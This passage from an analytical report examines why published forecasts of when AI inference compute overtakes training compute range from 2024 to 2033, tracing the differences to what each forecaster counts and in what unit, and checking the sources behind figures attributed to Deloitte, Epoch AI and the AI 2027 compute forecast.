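Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their method would be too easy to cheat, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to mislead the auditors. If that means six percentage points of total compute, the error would be small enough to distinguish a 40% inference share from a 60% one. If the share were close to half, the same error would leave the crossover date uncertain by almost two years, using S&P Global's figure for the gap between inference and training growth.

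Compute reports designed to enforce a slowdown may also classify doubtful cases in a way that makes the reports less useful for dating the crossover. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than leave out any real capabilities research. That makes sense for a limit on research, because companies would otherwise relabel their work to avoid it. But it would tend to overstate the share of compute used for development and understate the share used for inference.

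### Legal duties and outside assessments

Existing law mainly requires disclosure about training. Kumar and Manning explain that the extra duties in the EU AI Act have applied since August 2025 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This training count excludes failed experiments and all customer use, so even complete records from every developer wouldn't show what share of compute goes to inference.

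Dean and Larsen suggest that large developers first report their compute in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires them to publish. They would later move the reports into financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation, where false statements would carry heavier penalties. For now, companies would choose whether to include a compute split in their frameworks.

Stock market rules have produced more useful data so far. The listing documents of MiniMax and Z.ai contain enough detail to estimate both training and inference compute, while Anthropic's accounts combine the two in one line. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and must now report results every quarter, so its total compute spending will be much better documented, but its inference share will remain unknown if it keeps the same expense categories.

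Outside evaluators may be able to see more than developers publish. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor measurements such as compute allocation. These evaluators could in principle check directly how Anthropic divides its compute. But the proposal concerns the pace of research, so they may have no reason to publish how much compute goes to customers.

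An early assessment shows why they might need part of this information anyway. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI research had accelerated over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share falls below half once we allow for the extra compute Anthropic would have given its faster researchers. In his model, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45, so doubling research compute alone speeds up progress by about 37%. An audited series for Anthropic's development compute would test his argument, and subtracting that series from the company's total compute would give an upper limit on the compute used to serve customers.

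## Why published forecasts put the crossover anywhere from 2024 to 2033

Two market research firms published forecasts about two weeks apart in the summer of 2026, and their crossover dates differ by nine years. Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) puts the crossover in 2024, while ABI Research's *Inside the Fast-Rising AI Inference Market* (2026) forecasts it for 2033. Much of the difference arises because Futurum measures spending on managed AI services, while ABI measures the power capacity used by AI work in the cloud.

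Most other published dates fall between these two. IT之家's *Gartner预估2026年AI推理支出首次超越模型训练* (2026) reports Gartner's forecast that inference spending will first exceed training spending in 2026. IDC's *Inference to Overtake Training by 2027* (2026) covers only Japan. McKinsey's *The future AI workload* gives "by 2030", although its numbers imply a much earlier date.

| Forecaster | Published | Crossover | Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
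|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futurum Group | August 2026 | 2024 | Dollars | Managed training and inference services | Probably most chips that companies own |
| Deloitte | Late 2025 | 2025 to 2026 | "Compute", undefined | All AI computing | Not stated |
| Gartner | August 2026 | 2026 | Dollars | Rented cloud infrastructure for AI | Chips that companies own and use themselves |
| McKinsey | December 2025 | "By 2030"; its series implies 2026 | Gigawatts | AI data centres worldwide | Computing other than AI |
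| S&P Global | May 2026 | 2027 | Vendors' revenue | AI hardware, software and rented chips | Data preparation |
| IDC | April 2026 | 2027 | Spending | AI servers in Japan | Every other country |
| ABI Research | July 2026 | 2033 | Gigawatts | "External" AI workloads in the cloud | Probably the cloud companies' own AI work |

Futurum, IDC and ABI release a few headline numbers and sell the full reports, so outsiders can't see how they divide spending or power between training and inference.

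### Rented chips and managed services

Gartner's forecast covers cloud infrastructure that customers rent on demand to train and run AI models. Gartner expects this market to grow 96% in 2026 to $42 billion, with $23.3 billion going to inference and $19.0 billion to training.

That market is too small to include most of the computing that leading developers use. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, more than Gartner's total for all customers. The largest cloud companies are on course for $770 billion of capital spending this year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That is 18 times Gartner's total, though capital spending isn't directly comparable with a year's rent because it pays for buildings and for chips that last several years.

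Hardeep Singh, an analyst at Gartner, attributes the change to organisations moving from experiments to everyday use of AI. That seems a reasonable explanation for ordinary businesses, which mostly run models that somebody else trained, but we can learn little from it about the companies that train those models.

Futurum's figures have a similar limit because they probably leave out most of what OpenAI and Anthropic spend on development compute. Futurum puts spending on managed training at $16.3 billion in 2025, when those two companies spent roughly $12 billion. If its total included that money, everyone else in the world would have spent only about $4 billion on training.

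Futurum and Gartner also disagree, although both count services that customers buy from providers. Gartner's growth rate implies that its whole market was worth about $21 billion in 2025, less than the $23.1 billion that Futurum gives for inference alone. Futurum may count both what businesses spend on renting chips to run models themselves and what they pay providers per token, while Gartner may count only the chip rentals. That would lead Futurum to find more inference and an earlier crossover.

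IDC expects spending on AI servers for inference to overtake spending on those for training in Japan by 2027. It also expects inference spending to grow over ten percentage points a year faster than training spending from 2025 to 2030. If inference spending grows 12% a year and training spending 2%, roughly in line with IDC's forecast of 7.3% annual growth for Japanese AI infrastructure as a whole, training spending could have been at most about a fifth larger than inference spending in 2025 for the crossover to happen by 2027.

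Japan's crossover date is a poor guide to the world's. Japanese spending on AI infrastructure is growing much more slowly than global spending, and none of the five developers with the most compute is Japanese. A country that trains few large models can pass the crossover without any change in how the leading developers use their chips.

### Similar growth rates, different starting points

We can separate the effect of scope from the effect of growth assumptions by comparing three forecasts that publish figures for both 2025 and 2030.

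| Forecaster | Training divided by inference, 2025 | Growth gap, 2025 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Futurum Group | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| McKinsey | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| S&P Global | 1.26 | 0.14 |

The firms' growth gaps are similar. If we keep S&P's starting ratio and use the other firms' growth gaps, including the 0.16 in Gartner's forecast, the crossover stays between 2026.4 and 2027.3. If we keep S&P's growth gap and change the starting ratio, McKinsey's ratio gives 2025.7 and Futurum's gives 2022.5. Futurum's own date is later, 2024, because it estimates that the growth gap was much wider before 2025. These firms therefore disagree mainly about the 2025 split between training and inference, which depends on whose computing they count and in what unit.

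McKinsey dates the crossover "by 2030", but its figures imply that it comes in about 2026. It forecasts that inference will grow from 20.9 gigawatts in 2025 to 93.3 in 2030, while training grows from 23.1 to 62.2. If both grow at constant rates, each reaches about 28.2 gigawatts in 2026, and inference leads from then on. "By 2030" is still true, but a reader who takes 2030 as the predicted year will place the crossover about four years later than the figures do.

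McKinsey's starting level also looks high. Its two figures for 2025 add up to 44 gigawatts, but all the AI chips sold by the end of that year would have needed at most about 28 gigawatts. McKinsey may be counting older processors or data centre space that customers had reserved but not filled. If this extra capacity isn't split between training and inference in the same proportion as the rest, the starting ratio is wrong too.

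TrendForce (2026), another market research firm, expects a much faster shift at the five largest North American cloud companies, which own the most chips. It estimates that in 2026 they will increase their computing power for inference by about 122% and for training by more than 56%. That is a growth gap of about 0.35, two and a half times S&P's. Inference would overtake training at these companies during 2026 if inference started the year with at least 41% of their AI computing power.

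TrendForce also expects high-end training servers to make up about 55% of the AI servers shipped worldwide in 2026. It appears to classify servers by type of machine, so the figure doesn't show how companies will use them.

### Why ABI's date is so late

ABI Research's forecast starts with inference using 2 gigawatts in 2026, a tenth of McKinsey's worldwide figure for that year and about as much as OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. ABI describes the forecast as covering "external" cloud workloads, which presumably means work done for cloud companies' customers and excludes uses such as Google's AI answers in Search.

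ABI's public summary doesn't give a figure for training in 2026, but we can estimate one from its 2035 figures of 46 gigawatts for inference and a little over 35 for training. These imply a growth gap of about 0.14 after the 2033 crossover, the same as S&P's. If the gap were the same from 2026 on, training would be about 5.2 gigawatts in 2026, or 2.6 times inference. S&P's forecast puts training at only 1.1 times inference that year.

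Slow growth before 2030 probably also explains part of the delay. If so, the growth gap before 2030 would be narrower than 0.14, and training's lead in 2026 would be smaller than 2.6 to 1. ABI attributes the later acceleration to lower running costs for businesses and to better models that make more uses worthwhile. The public figures don't show how much of the delay comes from slow early growth and how much from training's initial lead.

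The date also depends on how much code AI models write. ABI expects code generation to grow 52% a year and to use 23.6 gigawatts by 2035, more than half of all inference. Its forecast implies that code generation uses about 0.5 gigawatts in 2026, and that all other inference uses about 1.5 gigawatts and grows roughly 35% a year. If code generation grew only as fast as the rest, inference would reach about 31 gigawatts in 2035 and still use less power than training. Faster adoption of coding agents would make the crossover happen sooner.

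Several of these forecasters sell to the market they describe. Futurum offers technology vendors research and publicity, and in its press release it advises them to compete on the cost and speed of inference. ABI advertises advice for AI suppliers and cloud companies. Both firms forecast fast growth in a market their clients want to enter, and both have a commercial reason to do so. But their commercial interests are much the same, so those interests can't explain the nine-year difference.

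### Where the two-thirds figure comes from

The widely repeated claim that inference accounts for two-thirds of AI compute comes from Deloitte, which predicted that inference would make up "roughly two-thirds of all compute" in 2026, up from a third in 2023 and half in 2025. Deloitte cites one source for these numbers, the World Economic Forum's *Scaling AI without breaking the grid* (2025).

That article is an opinion piece from January 2025 by Rodrigo Liang, chief executive of the chip company SambaNova. Liang wrote that training exceeded inference by about 2 to 1 in 2023. According to what he called an "emerging consensus", the two would be roughly equal in 2025, and inference would become dominant in 2026, with a widening lead. He cited no data and did not say who shared the consensus or whether he was measuring chips, energy or money.

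The article contains no two-thirds figure for 2026. Deloitte may have estimated it by extending Liang's series, but at a steady rate the series would not reach two-thirds until 2027. It goes from 2 to 1 in training's favour to equality in two years, which is a growth gap of about 0.35. Another year at that rate would give inference 59% in 2026. The growth gap would have to double for inference to reach two-thirds that year.

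Liang also had a commercial interest in the prediction. His article promotes SambaNova's hardware as faster and lower-power than Nvidia's, and Deloitte lists SambaNova among the companies that design chips for inference. Other numbers in the article are careless too. It gives New York City's electricity use as both 55 terawatt-hours a year and 10,000 gigawatt-hours a day, or about 3,650 terawatt-hours a year.

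The figure could still be right. Liang's starting point, an inference share of one third in 2023, is not far from Nvidia's estimate that inference brought in about 40% of its data centre revenue over roughly the same period. His prediction that inference would equal training in 2025 is within the plausible range for the world and near the top of the range for OpenAI. But Deloitte stated "half in 2025" as fact, although its source was a forecast from the first days of that year.

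It is also unclear what Deloitte's two-thirds would include. Deloitte argues that post-training, the work developers do to improve a model after pre-training, uses 30 times as much compute in aggregate as training the original model. If that is right and post-training counts as training, it is hard to see how training could be only a third of the total. Deloitte describes some post-training methods as a mixture of training and inference but doesn't explain how it divides their compute between the two.

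### The missing Epoch AI forecast

Another common claim is that Epoch AI expects inference to overtake training by 2030. On 28 May 2026, Miller (2026) reported in *The Future of AI*, an article for investors, that Epoch forecast computing power for running models would "outpace" the power needed to develop them by 2030. "Outpace" could mean that inference will grow faster than training or that it will use more computing power, and only the second meaning describes a crossover.

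The closest match in Epoch AI's published work is *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, though it fits neither meaning. It forecasts that leading developers will increase training and inference compute at about the same rate, four- to fivefold a year, which makes the growth gap about zero. It also states that inference had already received 60% to 80% of compute in the allocations it examined. If so, the crossover has already happened.

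Miller's article gives a forecast that inference will become larger than training by 2030, but a few sentences later it repeats the 60% to 80% range, according to which inference is already larger.

Epoch AI declined to forecast the crossover in a different report, which it wrote with the Electric Power Research Institute in August 2025. In its summary, Epoch wrote that the power used for AI was divided roughly equally between training, experiments and inference, and that it was "not clear how this split will evolve". Experiments are part of development, so by that estimate inference used only about a third of that power.

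This share is hard to reconcile with the 60% to 80% that Epoch gave a month later. The higher range fits older measurements at Google and Facebook, while the lower share is closer to what Epoch has since estimated for OpenAI in 2024.

Some of Miller's other numbers do have a basis in these reports. S&P Global described the August report as projecting that AI's power demand could pass 50 gigawatts by 2030, a figure Miller also gives. The report also estimated that AI could use over 5% of US generating capacity by then. Miller's stable share of about 5% "for training compute" may be a garbled version of that estimate.

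Epoch AI's work from the week of Miller's article doesn't contain the forecast either. Its analysis of a possible compute crunch, published three days before the article, contains no prediction about training. Epoch's 1 June newsletter lists that analysis and new findings on open models and capital spending, but nothing about a crossover. The 2030 forecast has no known original source, so there is no basis for citing it as Epoch's view unless one turns up.

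### What AI 2027 predicted for a leading developer

Some forecasts cover a single developer rather than all AI compute, so they leave out recommender systems, companies that only serve open-weight models, and most other users of AI chips. The most detailed is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. It estimates how a leading company would divide its compute, basing the 2024 figures on OpenAI.

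| Use of compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI research agents | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring models | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Inference (total of the last three uses) | 36% | 35% | 34% | 23% |

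Inference's share of the company's compute falls throughout the scenario, so the company moves away from the crossover. In 2027 it delays releasing its best models because they are more valuable for its own research. It runs so many AI researchers that the compute for their experiments becomes the main limit on progress. Dean still expects the compute for serving customers to grow from the equivalent of 75,000 H100s in 2024 to 2 million in 2027, but he expects other uses to grow faster.

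The totals depend on how we classify the compute used to generate synthetic data. A finished model generates this data, so an analyst who classified by type of computation would count that compute as inference. Inference would then make up 56% of the total in 2024 and 45% in late 2027, so the company would shift from mostly inference to mostly training.

Dean calls this part of his work a best guess rather than an informed forecast. His estimate of customer use in 2024 starts from a statement by OpenAI's chief executive that the company was generating 100 billion words a day. Dean allowed for growth during the year and for reasoning models using more tokens, and arrived at about 2 trillion input and output tokens a day. He calculated that processing them would take about 75,000 H100s at 10% utilisation.

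His 40% figure for training runs has weaker support. He describes it as consistent with one large pre-training run on 100,000 H100s for four months, followed by reinforcement learning on the same number for two and a half months. Together, those runs use 650,000 chip-months. He estimates that OpenAI had an average of 250,000 H100s that year, or 3 million chip-months, so the runs would account for only about 22% of its compute.

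### How Dean's forecast compares with events

Dean's forecasts of total compute have held up well so far. He expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates about 20 million. He expected the leading company to have an average of 1 million during 2025. Epoch's year-end estimates for OpenAI imply an average of about 900,000 if growth was steady.

He may have underestimated growth since then. He assumed the world's stock would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Emberson finds faster growth than that since 2022, and recent chip sales suggest a total closer to 50 million.

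The training runs, however, have been smaller and later than Dean forecast. He expected a run of 10²⁷ FLOP to finish by May 2025 and one of 4 × 10²⁷ by February 2026. For some time afterwards, the largest run known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is 9.4 × 10²⁶, which is roughly the size of Dean's first run but more than a year late. No known run has reached the size of his second, and GPT-6 Astra's would still be smaller even if the estimate were three times too low.

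If total compute grew about as expected but the largest runs were much smaller, developers must have been using more of their compute for something else. In 2024, OpenAI spent about two-thirds of its compute budget on experiments and other development work outside the final runs, which suggests that the compute went there. Epoch AI's figures for MiniMax and Z.ai suggest the same. Dean allotted only 24% to synthetic data and experiments combined. Some of the difference could come from his category of "training runs", which may include large runs whose models OpenAI never released.

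Dean also expected inference's share to slip from 36% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, but at OpenAI it rose from about 26% of compute spending to somewhere between 35% and 52%. His 2025 figure is at the bottom of that plausible range. He forecast the large shift towards experiments for 2027, so we can't yet test that part of his forecast.

### How the model-count paper uses Dean's figures

Kumar and Manning took their split of compute from Dean's forecast but made two changes that matter for the crossover. Dean's 40% covers a company's training runs in general. Kumar and Manning apply it only to the training of models that developers release, and they extend it from one leading company to the whole industry. Recommender systems and companies that only serve models would lower the industry's training share, so the 40% is probably even less accurate for the industry as a whole.

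The share they leave for everything else rises by ten percentage points in 2027. In Dean's forecast, the increase comes from research experiments, while inference's share falls by about a third between 2026 and late 2027.

Kumar and Manning also expect compute for AI work to grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two rates. They give three-quarters of the weight to 3.4-fold growth, which they attribute to Dean. But Dean calculated that rate for the leading company alone, by multiplying 2.25-fold growth in the world's compute by 1.5-fold growth in that company's share of it. Kumar and Manning treat the 1.5 as growth in the share of the world's AI chips that is put to use. One company can increase its share for several years at the expense of others, but the industry as a whole can't.

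The remaining quarter of the weight goes to 6.3-fold growth, the rate at which total training compute for notable models grew from 2017 to 2023. Kumar and Manning apply this rate to inference as well by assuming that the split between training and inference compute stayed roughly constant over those years. Because their growth rate rests partly on this assumption, it can't be used as evidence of when inference overtakes training.
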